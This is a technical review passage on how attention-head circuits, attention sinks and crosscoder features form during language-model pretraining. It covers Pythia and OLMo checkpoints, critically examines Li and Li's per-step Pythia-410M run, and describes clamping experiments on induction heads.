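$$\text{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th singular value of the matrix of outputs, which measures how much the outputs vary along one direction. PR is 1 if a head always writes along one line and $n$ if it uses $n$ directions equally. In Pythia 1B's strongest induction head, PR rises from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, when the head shows no preference for the induction target. PR then halves before climbing to 48 at 6.3 billion tokens, where the head passes the test. All ten induction heads that Xu checked had a raised PR at or before the checkpoint where they qualified.

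This could be useful as a progress measure, a quantity that shows a circuit growing before the behaviour it supports changes. But heads that don't do induction also have high values, including general-purpose heads in the first two layers, so a rising PR shows that a head's output is becoming more varied, but not what the head will end up doing.

### The same function with different heads

After a function has appeared, the heads that perform it can change, which is called turnover. In Pythia-160M, Tigges and colleagues found a name-mover head in layer 4 that acquires its behaviour after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly loses it at 30 billion. The model's main successor head weakens towards the end of training, while a head in layer 11 takes on more of the same behaviour. Performance on the tasks stays roughly level throughout.

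Tigges and colleagues worked out how the fully trained Pythia-160M solves the John-and-Mary task so that they could check whether the method changes when the heads do. Induction heads identify the name that occurs twice, with help in larger Pythia models from heads that detect repeated tokens. S-inhibition heads then use this information to steer the name-mover heads away from that name. The name-mover heads raise the probability of the other name, while copy-suppression heads lower the probability of the repeated one.

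For each stage, they then measured how much performance depended on the expected heads, as a share of how much it depended on all the components that could have played that part. After the circuit first forms, these shares stay fairly steady, generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final stage. In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, they found no sudden shifts when individual heads came and went.

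This is good evidence that the same method persists, although it covers only one task. It doesn't rule out other methods, because the researchers chose the heads again at each checkpoint by testing for the behaviours that the finished model's method requires. A second method running alongside it would appear only as part of what these heads don't explain.

Xu also finds turnover among induction heads. The Jaccard overlap between the first set of heads to pass the test and the final set is 0.33 in Pythia 1B, 0.33 in OLMo 1B and 0.29 in OLMoE. The final sets contain only three to six heads, so a single head can change the overlap considerably. The overlaps are also low for different reasons. OLMo keeps all its early heads and adds others later, which is growth rather than turnover. Pythia and OLMoE lose early heads, and OLMoE's two strongest fall from selectivities of 165 and 156 to 3 and 1.

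To test whether heads still contribute to induction after they stop attending like induction heads, Xu set heads' outputs to zero and measured accuracy on the repeated-pair test. In Pythia, removing the early heads that later faded lowers accuracy by 10.2 percentage points at the checkpoint where they first qualify as induction heads. Removing them at the end of training, when they have become attention sinks (explained below), has no measurable effect.

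In OLMoE, the effect of removing an early head depends on what the head has become. Removing one that became an attention sink has almost no effect. One of the two strongest early heads now attends to the previous occurrence of the current token, and removing it still causes a 3.1-point drop. Another head always attended to duplicates and never passed the attention test for induction, yet removing it causes a 3.2-point drop, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer. The test evidently misses some heads that matter for induction.

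Xu argues that finding the earlier A is one step in the induction circuit, so the first of these heads changed function within the circuit. This is plausible but unproven. The standard circuit uses a previous-token head and needs no duplicate detector. Olsson and colleagues saw signs in GPT-2 of a second mechanism that does use one, but Xu does not show that OLMoE has it.

The function also may not have stayed constant while the heads changed. At the end of training, the models got only 4–5% of the repeated-pair test right. Removing a few heads from the early checkpoints lowered accuracy by about 10 points, so accuracy must have been at least about 10% then and later fallen by half or more. Random tokens with a single repeated pair are very unlike ordinary text, so the models may not have got worse at induction where it is useful. But the drop makes Xu's case for pure turnover weaker than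 that of Tigges and colleagues, who could show that task performance stayed steady.

### Attention sinks

An attention head distributes its attention with a softmax function. If $s_j$ is the match between the current query and the key at position $j$, the weight on that position is

$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

A head's attention weights are all positive and add up to 1, so it must always attend to something. When no position holds anything relevant, many heads in trained models put most of their attention on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. A first token used this way is called an attention sink. The head that Li and Subramani found attending mainly to the start-of-text marker behaves this way.

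Xu counts a head as a sink head if the first token is its strongest preference, with a selectivity above 30. By the end of training, 58% of heads in Pythia 1B, 81% in OLMo 1B and 76% in OLMoE are sink heads. Unlike induction heads, sink heads do not revert at later checkpoints, so their number only grows. They generally start in the middle layers and spread outwards, but none appear in the first two layers of any model. OLMoE has none in its third layer until about halfway through training.

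The paper's main claim is that attention sinks form 10 to 20 times later than induction heads in OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Induction heads count as formed once three heads pass the induction test, which happens at 23 billion tokens in OLMo and 20 billion in OLMoE. For attention sinks, the threshold is half of all heads, or 128, which OLMo reaches at 264 billion tokens and OLMoE at 419 billion. This threshold is so much higher that a model would reach it later even if both kinds of head started forming together. With a threshold of 10% of heads, OLMoE's gap shrinks to a factor of two. About nine of OLMoE's heads are already sinks at its first public checkpoint, so the public checkpoints can't show which kind came first in that model.

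OLMo 1B offers better evidence that sink heads and induction heads form at different times, because Xu's main table shows no sink heads at 52 billion tokens, although the paper elsewhere reports the first at 10 billion. For all three models, the data do support the claim that sinks keep spreading long after the number of induction heads has levelled off.

### Does OLMo 1B have a sharp sink transition?

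The share of sink heads in OLMo 1B rises from 7.4% to 70.3% between 117 and 264 billion tokens. Xu calls this a sharp phase transition and contrasts it with gradual growth in the other two models. Xu has only the two endpoints, so the rise might have taken a few hundred steps or the whole 70,000-step interval. The paper describes the two endpoints as adjacent published checkpoints, but they belong to a selection spaced at roughly equal ratios. The public series evidently includes more checkpoints, because Bayazit and colleagues use ones at 4 and 33 billion tokens that are not in Xu's selection. Xu acknowledges that more closely spaced checkpoints could make the change look sharper or smoother.

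The contrast with the other models also depends on the time axis. The table shows the average growth rate over one interval of rapid growth in each model, calculated from Xu's counts.

| Model | Interval (billion tokens) | Share of heads that are sinks | Points gained per billion tokens | Points gained per doubling of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6.3 to 21 | 10.9% to 29.7% | 1.3 | 11 |
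| OLMo 1B | 117 to 264 | 7.4% to 70.3% | 0.43 | 54 |
| OLMoE | 21 to 105 | 3.5% to 42.2% | 0.46 | 17 |

OLMo changes fastest per doubling, so its curve looks abrupt on a logarithmic axis. Per billion tokens, though, it changes no faster than OLMoE and about a third as fast as Pythia. These rates are averages and could hide a sudden jump, but the available data do not establish one.

Xu attributes the different shapes to architecture, reasoning that OLMo 1B and OLMoE were trained on the same data, a filtered web corpus called DCLM, so the difference must come from OLMoE's experts. But Bayazit and colleagues took their sample of OLMo 1B's training data from another corpus, Dolma. They may have used a different release of the model, although their checkpoints, like Xu's, start at 2 billion tokens and end at about 3 trillion. If Xu's OLMo 1B was also trained on Dolma, the two models differ in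 both data and architecture, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

The other half of the argument, that Pythia and OLMo differ only in their data, has a similar weakness. Xu describes the two models as having different transformer designs, and OLMo has twice as many heads. With only one training run per model, ordinary variation between runs could also explain some of the contrast.

### The order of parts in a larger circuit

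Sinks have a role in a more elaborate circuit. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces this circuit in three finished models with 3 to 4 billion weights. The prompt lists short sentences from two classes, such as film reviews and remarks about food, and follows each with a label for its class, such as *foo* or *bar*. Because the labels are arbitrary, the model must learn the rule from the prompt to label a new sentence.

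In Qwen3-4B, about twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence into the position of its label. About ninety heads in the upper layers, called readers, compare these stored classes with the class of the new sentence and copy the matching labels. Readers work like induction heads, except that they match classes instead of tokens.

Whether the readers retrieve anything depends partly on a signal that some label has occurred more than once. Without it, much of their attention goes to the first position and the model favours no label. Gao and Gao call this the null action. Information the readers get from the first position still seems to affect the output when no label repeats, since erasing it reduces the model's preference for the correct label by 0.33 nats, compared with no measurable effect when labels do repeat.

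To see when these abilities appear, they tested six checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B and five of OLMo 2 7B with thirty prompts of each type. Both models could copy a repeated label at the earliest checkpoint tested (21 billion tokens for the 1B model and 42 billion for the 7B). The 1B model learned the null action, withholding a label when none repeats, later. It still produced a label on 60–73% of these prompts up to 315 billion tokens, but on only 3–17% from 839 billion onwards. It never learned to retrieve labels by class. The 7B model was already withholding labels at its first checkpoint and could retrieve them by class by 630 billion tokens.

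Gao and Gao conclude that copying comes first, then the null action, then retrieval by class. Neither model shows all three appearing in order, so they infer the sequence from the first two stages in one model and the last two in the other. The inference is reasonable, and retrieval by class had to come late because it needs the class records. But the evidence is mostly behavioural, and the mechanism may differ between checkpoints. Removing the heads that detect repeated labels makes the finished 1B model produce labels *more* often when none repeat, the opposite of the effect in the finished 7B model.

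The null action may also depend on the training data. Gao and Gao trained small transformers from scratch on an artificial version of the task. In six runs where retrieving a label was always correct, no signal for repeated labels formed. They then changed the data so that retrieval failed whenever no label repeated. Four of five runs learned this version, and all four developed the signal. The other parts formed in both versions, so at least in these small models, the signal forms only when the training data make it useful.

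### Following features with crosscoders

A single head or neuron often does several things, so some researchers follow learned features instead. A sparse autoencoder can find features at one checkpoint, but training a separate one at each checkpoint gives lists that do not line up. Feature 12 on one list has no connection to feature 12 on the next. A crosscoder solves this by learning one list for several checkpoints at once. If $a^{\theta}(x)$ is the model's activation vector for token $x$ at checkpoint $\theta$, the crosscoder computes

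$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\theta} W_{\text{enc}}^{\theta}\, a^{\theta}(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^{\theta}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}^{\theta} f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}^{\theta}.$$

The first equation combines the activations from all the checkpoints into one set of feature values, using a function $\sigma$ that leaves most of these values at zero. The second reconstructs each checkpoint's activations from those shared values, using a separate decoder matrix for each checkpoint. Column $i$ of that matrix is the direction of feature $i$ at that checkpoint.

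Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises large feature values and long decoder columns. If a feature for plural nouns exists at step 10,000 but not at step 100, the penalty shrinks its column for step 100 almost to zero. The length of the column can therefore be used to measure how strongly the feature is present at each checkpoint.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied this method to a middle layer of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints from step 0 to the end of training. They found two main groups of features. Features in the first group exist in the untrained network, weaken and recover around step 128 (270 million tokens), and then gradually fade. Those in the second group emerge during training, and most start to form around step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens).

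A crosscoder can pick up differences between tokens that exist even in a random network, so the features present at the start of training are not evidence of learned specialisation.

Before step 1,000, the model seems to learn mostly simple statistics. Ge and colleagues found that its predictions quickly approach the true frequencies of single tokens and of pairs of adjacent tokens. Over the same period, the loss falls close to the lowest value possible for a predictor that sees only the previous token. To improve further, the model has to use more of the context, which plausibly explains why other features start forming at that point.

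Ge and colleagues describe this as a transition between two phases of learning, but individual features peak at many different times, some reaching full strength abruptly and others gradually. The neighbouring checkpoints are at steps 512 and 2,000, so "around step 1,000" covers a roughly fourfold range of training steps.

They also report that most features turn by almost 90 degrees around step 1,000. This is less striking than it sounds, because the measurement covers features that emerge during training, and their decoder columns are close to zero before they form. The direction of such a short vector means little, and two unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

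Features that respond to more complicated patterns tend to appear later. In Pythia-6.9B, features that depend on the previous token mostly appear between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Ge and colleagues also had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5. The correlation between a feature's rating and the time of its peak strength was 0.31, so rated complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in timing.

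Induction has no single date, even within one family of models. In Pythia, induction heads appear soon after 2 billion tokens, but the dates for induction features are later (step 10,000 is at 21 billion tokens). The two studies measure different things. A head passes its test once it attends to the right place in random text. An induction feature is a direction in one middle layer that becomes active when a pattern repeats and helps to predict what comes next. The general ability to find repetitions could come first, and features for particular kinds of repetition could follow over a much longer period.

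For subject–verb agreement, Ge and colleagues traced which features in Pythia-160M raise the probability of the correct verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". A feature for plural nouns contributes first, followed by one for plural subjects. Later features mark where a phrase like "near the desk" ends. The largest contributor changes among three of the features, so turnover occurs among features too. Removing a few tens of features is enough to disrupt performance, so the crosscoder has found parts that the model uses.

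Bayazit and colleagues also studied agreement, but trained each crosscoder on only two or three checkpoints, chosen where accuracy or activations changed noticeably. For each feature $i$ and checkpoint $c$, they estimated the indirect effect $\text{IE}_i^c$, which is how far removing the feature shifts the model towards the wrong verb. They then expressed it as a share of the total across the checkpoints:

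$$\text{RelIE}_i^c = \frac{|\text{IE}_i^c|}{\sum_{c'} |\text{IE}_i^{c'}|}.$$

In Pythia-1B, a feature that detects the word fragment *-ans* has shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15 at 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens, so it matters most at the first checkpoint. A detector for plural nouns that refer to people, such as *students* and *bloggers*, has shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30. A detector for nouns formed from verbs, such as *performance*, has shares of 0.00, 0.18 and 0.82. As training proceeds, the features that matter most shift from detecting particular fragments and words towards detecting grammatical categories.

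The shares do not show how large a feature's effect is, since a feature with a tiny effect at one checkpoint and none at the others would score 1.0 there. Bayazit and colleagues reduce this problem by examining only the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint. They also compare just three checkpoints, so they cannot tell when a change happened between 4 and 286 billion tokens. Still, Pythia-1B's accuracy on agreement is stable across that gap, while the features behind it change considerably. Similarly, OLMo 1B's accuracy mostly levels off after 33 billion tokens, but the activations continue to shift until training ends at 3 trillion.

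## A run measured at every one of its first steps

Pythia's public checkpoints include only nine from the first 165 steps, counting the untrained model. To fill these gaps, Li and Li retrained Pythia-410M and recorded attribution scores for 14 tasks at every step. They did this twice with the same architecture and the same stream of text, once using 16-bit numbers and once using 32-bit numbers, but they could not confirm that the runs were otherwise identical.

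The paper concludes that tasks already have partly separate sets of neurons before training, that this separation sharpens in two sudden jumps, and that it sharpens only in the domain the model is learning. The measurements are unusually detailed, but they support these conclusions less well than the paper suggests.

The 165 steps also cover a very short period of training, about 346 million tokens, or 0.1% of a full Pythia run. The learning rate was still rising over these steps, from $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $9 \times 10^{-5}$. Biderman and colleagues list a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ for this model.

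### The lists and the baseline

The tasks come from Han and colleagues. Eight test language, two test reasoning about other minds, and four test physical reasoning (temperature, solubility, elasticity and buoyancy). For each task, Li and Li list the 983 neurons with the highest positive attribution scores. The overlaps between these lists reported below are single-sided unless marked as Jaccard.

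Fourteen tasks make 91 pairs, but the main results follow just one of them. It belongs to a group of three language tasks that test whether a noun agrees with an earlier *this*, *that*, *these* or *those*:

- In the regular task, "This hat disgusts that" should continue with *boy*. The alternative prompt ends in *those* and needs *boys*.
- In the irregular task, "Some customers know these" should continue with *men*. The alternative ends in *this* and needs *man*.
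- In the adjective task, "All guests had broken this bad" should continue with *dish*. The alternative ends in *these bad* and needs *dishes*.

The main series is the overlap between the regular and irregular tasks. Li and Li argue that the 1% overlap between random lists is the wrong baseline, because many tasks share neurons in early layers whatever they test. They instead divide by 0.042, the average overlap at step 1 between the adjective task and each of the other two, which they call the attribution substrate. An overlap of 0.153 is about 15 times the random level but only 3.6 times the substrate.

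It is still a poor general baseline because it comes from two pairs that both include the adjective task. An appendix gives a Jaccard overlap of 0.060 between syntax and physics neurons, apparently at the start of the run. If the two lists are equally long, this converts to a single-sided overlap of 0.11, and 0.153 would be only about 1.4 times that baseline.

### Overlap in an untrained network

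At step 0, the regular and irregular tasks overlap by 0.153, while the adjective task overlaps with each of them by less than 0.03. The pattern is repeatable, with a regular–irregular overlap at step 1 of 0.140 in one run and 0.142 in the other. This overlap also varies little with the random starting weights.

Li and Li call this map "pre-carved" to describe an alignment between the structure of the inputs, the random features and the output layer. They don't claim that an untrained network contains circuits.

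An obvious reason for such an alignment is that the regular and irregular tasks share inputs, since both swap the same few determiners. The prompts and Pythia's architecture also suggest a more specific explanation, which is this reference's inference rather than Li and Li's.

In many transformers, the MLP in each layer reads the residual stream after attention has updated it. Pythia runs the two in parallel. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, describe an earlier model with the same arrangement, in which each layer computes

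$$x + \text{Attn}(\text{LN}_1(x)) + \text{FF}(\text{LN}_2(x)).$$

Here $x$ is the stream, FF is the MLP, and LN is a rescaling step. Information about word order enters only inside the attention term, so the MLP in the first layer (layer 0) receives just the vector for the token at its own position. A layer-0 neuron has the same activation for *bad* whatever came before it.

Han and colleagues' method reads attribution at the last token of the prompt, and in the adjective task both prompts end in the same adjective. For every layer-0 neuron, the score is then

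$$a_i = \big(z_i(\textit{bad}) - z_i(\textit{bad})\big) \times \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = 0.$$

Li and Li find that the adjective task's layer-0 attribution is exactly zero, and they list this as an anomaly. It is still exactly zero late in the run because training cannot change it. Their separate estimate of neurons' effects on the loss is also zero in layer 0, but the same explanation applies only if that estimate also uses a difference between the two prompts.

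The prompts in the other two tasks mostly end in the determiner itself. The exceptions arise because *BLiMP* (2019), the benchmark that supplied the original sentences, includes compound nouns such as "that grocery store". For prompts ending in *that* and *those*, each layer-0 neuron has the same difference in activation in both tasks, and only the gradients can differ.

A rough calculation shows how much overlap this could produce. The regular and irregular tasks each have about 40% of their listed neurons in layer 0, or about 393 of that layer's 4,096 neurons. Two random selections of that size would share about 38 neurons. If the activation differences are identical but the gradients are unrelated, and both are roughly normally distributed, the expected overlap roughly doubles to 80. Li and Li give a starting layer-0 count of 90 for this pair, which is close if it refers to shared neurons.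 Across all layers, the two lists share about 138 neurons at step 1. Later layers could supply much of the rest, because their inputs in an untrained network probably still depend heavily on the current token.

The adjective task, by contrast, cannot share any layer-0 neurons with the other two, which reduces its overlap with them and therefore the substrate. The regular–irregular pair looks special partly because the comparison task's prompts have a different kind of ending.

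This explanation also fits the stability of the 40% share, because a layer-0 neuron at the last position cannot respond to the body of the prompt. The share barely moved across the six versions of the prompts that Li and Li tested, including some with random strings in the body. In another test, "mismatch" prompts raised the adjective task's layer-0 share from zero to about 40%, which also fits the explanation if the two prompts in each pair ended in different tokens.

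The word-insertion tests are harder to reconcile with it. Li and Li inserted a random word or punctuation between the determiner and the noun, and the number of layer-0 neurons on the list fell only from 428 to 409 or 410. If both prompts in a pair received the same inserted token, the number should have fallen to zero. The result fits only if the inserted tokens differed between the two prompts, or if the scores came from another position. It is plausible that the two prompts received different random words, but less plausible that they received different punctuation marks.

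Li and Li treat the contrast between inserted words and adjectives as an unsolved contradiction. Checking the last tokens of the modified prompts would show whether it is a contradiction. The physics tasks are another test. All four use prompts that end in "Answer:", so their layer-0 scores should also be exactly zero.

### How sharp are the jumps?

For the first 17 steps, the regular–irregular overlap stays between 0.13 and 0.16. In the 32-bit run, it rises by 0.067 between steps 18 and 19, then varies between 0.24 and 0.44. It rises by another 0.154 between steps 79 and 80 and ends up between 0.53 and 0.61. The 16-bit run has a similar pattern at slightly different steps.

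| | 16-bit run | 32-bit run |
|---|---|---|
| Early jump | +0.080, steps 23–25 | +0.067, steps 18–19 |
| Late jump | +0.142, steps 74–75 | +0.154, steps 79–80 |
| Growth in shared neurons during the early jump | 121% | 71% |
| Earlier shared neurons kept during that jump | 44% | 60% |

Li and Li express the size of a jump in units of $\sigma$, a robust estimate of the usual change from one step to the next. The late jump in the 32-bit run is $20.4\sigma$ if $\sigma$ is estimated from the quiet first 17 steps, but $6.2\sigma$ if it is estimated from the whole run. They report the early jump only with the estimate from the quiet steps, as $8.9\sigma$. With the whole-run estimate it is about $2.7\sigma$, which isn't remarkable in a series this noisy.

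In the 32-bit run, Li and Li alternated between two attribution "slots", using one on odd steps and the other on even steps, so every step-to-step change compares one slot with the other. They acknowledge that this creates an artificial two-step rhythm but leave it in the data. A constant difference between the slots could not produce a lasting rise, but it would enlarge some jumps and shrink others.

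Later in the same run, the overlap falls by 0.151 and then rises by 0.149 between steps 114 and 116, for reasons Li and Li cannot identify. This swing is almost as large as the late jump, and it involves a single odd-numbered step. It is the clearest sign that a one-step change of 0.15 is not enough to show that the model has reorganised.

The late jump is more convincing than the early one because the overlap stays high afterwards. After the early jump in the 16-bit run, the overlap drops back to 0.19 at steps 34–35 before recovering to 0.30. Both runs are evidence of a large increase within the first 85 steps, but weaker evidence that it happened in exactly two separate jumps.

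Li and Li also argue that the learning rate doesn't explain the late jump. In the 32-bit run, the late jump was 2.36 times the size of the early one, while the learning rate was 3.33 times as high. (The 2.36 figure uses 0.065 for the early jump, although the paper gives 0.067 elsewhere.) This rules out little beyond strict proportionality between learning rate and jump size. A higher learning rate could still help push the network past a threshold. Repeating the training with a different learning-rate schedule would test this, but Li and Li did not do so.

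A particular batch of text is a less likely trigger for the jumps in overlap. If both runs received their batches in the same order, such a batch should have caused a jump at the same step in both, but the jumps happen about five steps apart. Li and Li found loss spikes that do occur at matching steps, including one at step 108, and they attribute those spikes to the data.

Some increase in overlap is unsurprising, because both tasks depend on learning that a plural noun usually follows *these* or *those*. Ge and colleagues found that Pythia learns the frequencies of adjacent tokens before step 1,000. As it does, the gradients for *boys* and *men* should become more alike, and the two tasks should come to use more of the same neurons. That increase would be little evidence about whether language separates from other domains, because it would come from the model treating two versions of one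 rule alike.

### A small core among changing members

The set of neurons shared by the regular and irregular tasks changes a great deal even as it grows. In the 32-bit run, 2,303 different neurons belong to the set at some point in the first 85 steps, but only 165 belong to it at both step 24 and step 80. Another 240 are in the set at step 24 but not at step 80, and 353 are in it at step 80 but not at step 24.

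These counts imply that the shared set had 405 members at step 24 and 518 at step 80. The stable core made up about 41% of the set at step 24 and 32% at step 80. Li and Li also state that the core makes up at least 90% of the set from step 24 onwards, which contradicts their counts. They may have meant that at least 90% of the core was in the set.

Elsewhere, they report no turnover for these two tasks, but they count turnover only when a list loses more than half its members in a single step. A list that never loses that many at once can still have mostly different members fifty steps later. Some of the churn may come from the measurement. Alternating between slots would move borderline neurons in and out of the shared set, and 1,124 neurons enter and leave it at least three times.

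The turnover in the lists also limits what "pre-carved" can mean. Li and Li report that many of the neurons on the final lists already had positive scores at step 1 (79% in the 16-bit run and 53–64% in the 32-bit run). But in an untrained network, about half of all neurons should have positive scores by chance. A stricter test is whether a neuron was already on the list. Of the neurons on the three agreement tasks' lists at step 85 of the 32-bit run, only 10–22% were on the same lists at step 1, although this is well above the 1% expected by chance.

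### A gradient difference that does not reach the weights

Li and Li also asked whether the shared regular–irregular neurons crowd out those used for the adjective task. They added up the size of the gradients reaching each group. The regular–irregular group's total was 2.25 times the adjective group's at first and 2.73 times later. The ratio of the adjective group's total to the regular–irregular group's was 9.5 to 11.5 standard deviations below its value for random groups of the same size.

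They call this "relative deprivation", but it had no visible effect on the weights. The two groups received updates of about the same size, and the ratio of their weight sizes stayed close to 1. This is probably because the optimiser, AdamW, divides each weight's smoothed gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size, so consistently large gradients don't produce correspondingly large updates.

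The way the groups were chosen may also explain part of the gradient difference. Attribution scores include a gradient, so selecting high scorers favours neurons with large gradients. The adjective group also has no members in layer 0, where the other group is concentrated, and random groups of equal size don't correct for that. Li and Li say the difference is only correlational. In the 32-bit run, the model does begin to learn the adjective task after step 92, but at about a tenth of the other tasks' strength.

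### What "learned" means after 165 steps

Third, Li and Li conclude that overlap rises above the baseline only in domains the model is learning. To identify those domains, they estimate how neurons' activity affects the loss on each task. The estimate for language goes from −0.29 to −1.77, where a more negative number means a larger reduction in loss. For physics and reasoning about other minds, it stays within 0.05 of zero.

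Li and Li use different measures for language and physics. For language, they track one pair of nearly identical tasks against the fixed substrate. For physics, they divide the average overlap among physics tasks by the average overlap with other domains. This ratio stays near 1.02, so the physics tasks do not form a separate group. But the ratio would be the same if both averages tripled, so it does not show whether overlap grew.

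Jaccard overlap seems to have risen across the whole battery of tasks. It rises from 0.029 to 0.086 between physics and reasoning about other minds, the two domains the model was supposedly not learning, and from 0.060 to 0.178 between syntax and physics. The appendix doesn't label the endpoints, but they appear to be the start and end of the main period. If so, the results support only the narrower finding that the physics tasks did not come to resemble each other more than they resembled other tasks.

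Steps 19–23 are an exception even to this. The elasticity and buoyancy tasks overlap by 0.395 to 0.499, and the physics ratio briefly reaches 1.65. This coincides with the early jump in the language tasks, so part of that jump may reflect a change throughout the network. The timing of the first physics effect also depends on how Li and Li rank the neurons. It appears at about step 19 under one ranking and about step 91 under another, and almost never appears under a third.

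A falling loss also doesn't mean that the model can do the task. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) tested ten versions of Pythia-410M trained from different random seeds. The models had to choose between *is* and *are* after prompts like "The key to the cabinet", and an answer counted as correct only if the model was right for both the singular and the plural version. At steps 256 and 512, the models preferred the singular verb whatever the subject, and none reached 2% accuracy. By step 2,000, median accuracy was 96.9%.

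Li and Li's measurements end long before this point. Agreement with an adjacent determiner is easier than agreement with a distant subject, and a model might learn it sooner. Still, at step 165 "the domain being learned" probably means that the model is picking up the domain's word frequencies and common word pairs, not that it has acquired a grammatical ability.

Yao and colleagues also tracked an agreement circuit after the ability appeared. At each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest group of top-ranked neurons at the subject that passed two tests. Replacing the neurons' activations with average values had to remove at least half of the model's preference for the right verb, and replacing them with values from the opposite prompt had to move the preference at least halfway to that prompt's answer. In most runs, this group shrank during roughly the first half of training, while accuracy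 stayed fairly steady.

The neurons in these groups were much more stable than those on Li and Li's lists. In Pythia-1B, the group had 42 neurons at step 8,000 and 21 at step 18,000, all of them from the earlier 42. The attention heads that carry the subject's number to the verb changed more. None of the models Yao and colleagues examined had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training. The lists from the first 85 steps are therefore a poor guide to the circuit a model has once it can do the task.

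### What Li and Li leave open

Li and Li do not claim to know why the adjective task differs from the other two. They have designed a set of 22 tasks that vary features such as the distance between the related words and the form of the answer, but have not run them. They could score these tasks on saved checkpoints from steps 0, 1, 25, 50 and 85 without retraining. If the explanation based on Pythia's layer 0 is right, the design also needs to control whether each pair of prompts ends in the same token, or the new results could have the same confound.

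The cause of the late jump is also unknown. They suggest it could be a threshold that the network reaches gradually, a shift in how gradients are distributed, or the order of the data. They propose comparing the gradient differences with how often each construction occurs in the training text. If the two match, word statistics could explain the differences without competition between groups of neurons.

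Li and Li's most ambitious plan concerns model size. They say that separate physics neurons are absent from the Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion weights but present in the one with 2.8 billion, and they describe this as relayed evidence from the public checkpoints. They predict that a physics module will form only after the model starts to learn the physics tasks. Under the criteria they fixed in advance, the loss must fall steadily by more than 10%, and the overlap measure must then rise above 1.5 and stay there for at least five steps.

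The plan starts by training the 2.8-billion-weight model for 50 steps, or about 105 million tokens, to look for early jumps and gradient differences. Both late jumps in the smaller model came after step 50, so a run this short could miss similar jumps in the larger one. Testing the physics prediction requires a later stage with longer training. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published results from the 2.8-billion-weight model, replicated the original runs or replied to them.

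## Controlled experiments on how specialised attention heads form

Checkpoints from one training recipe can't show how a circuit would have formed with other data, or if one part of it had been ready sooner. Researchers can test such changes by training their own models, although they usually have to work with small models or artificial tasks. Most of these experiments concern induction heads.

### Clamping parts of an induction circuit

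Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on a task that requires in-context learning. Each sequence shows two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then repeats one of the characters, and the model has to give its label. The labels change at random between sequences, so memorising them doesn't help.

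The model soon learns to pick one of the two labels in the sequence, which gives 50% accuracy, and then stops improving for a long time. The loss then drops suddenly as induction heads form, and accuracy reaches 99.99%.

To find the cause of the drop, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping. Throughout training, they replaced some of the network's activations with ideal values and let the rest learn as usual. If the loss still had a plateau and a sudden drop, the parts that were learning were enough to produce them.

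| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Long plateau, then a sudden drop |
| Perfect previous-token attention in one head | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token step | Matching and copying in layer 2 | Plateau, then a sharper drop |
| Copying | Matching, across both layers | Short plateau, then a quick drop |
| The previous-token step and copying | Matching in layer 2 | Close to a smooth exponential |
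| Matching, across both layers | Copying | Smooth exponential |

They conclude that three subcircuits interact to produce the drop. One attends to the previous token and copies it forward, one matches the current token against these copied tokens, and one copies the chosen label to the output. Each is of little use without the others, so all three develop slowly at first. Earlier accounts concentrated on the first two and treated the third as easy.

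The table supports this account for matching and copying, since the model learns each one fairly smoothly when everything else is in place. No run left the model with only the previous-token step to learn, so the claim that it also learns this step smoothly is an inference.

The division also explains why some data delay the drop. More characters in the data set make only matching slower to learn, while more labels slow only copying.

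Several heads in the trained network do the same job. Removing the strongest induction head lowers accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet the network reaches 98% accuracy when that head is the only one left on in the second layer. A head may therefore be performing a function even if removing it from a checkpoint has little effect.

### Nineteen quantities, three of which suffice

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derived a similar three-part division mathematically. Their task has $N$ pairs of items and labels, followed by a query that repeats one of the items. They simplified the transformer so that each layer's output is placed beside its input instead of being added to it.

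This network has $28D^2$ weights, where $D$ is the length of the vectors for items and labels, or 114,688 weights when $D = 64$. Muşat and colleagues prove that the weights move along only 19 directions during training. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that each update uses the average gradient over all possible data, and that rotating the data leaves its distribution unchanged. Rotation therefore cannot change the average gradient, which restricts the weights to combinations of 19 simple patterns. Moving along each direction changes the strength of one pattern.

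In their training runs, three of these quantities grow much larger than the rest, and together they form an induction head:

- $\alpha$ makes each label attend to the item just before it;
- $\beta$ makes the query attend to the label whose stored item matches it;
- $\gamma$ sends the retrieved label to the output.

When only these three quantities could change, the induction head formed slightly sooner than before, so the other 16 are unnecessary, at least on this task.

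They then worked out how long the three take to reach a value of ½:

$$T_\gamma = \Theta(N), \qquad T_\beta = \Theta(N^2), \qquad T_\alpha = \Theta(N^2), \qquad T_\gamma < T_\beta < T_\alpha .$$

The symbol $\Theta$ gives the rate of growth for large $N$. The whole head takes time proportional to $N^2$, so doubling the number of pairs roughly quadruples the time.

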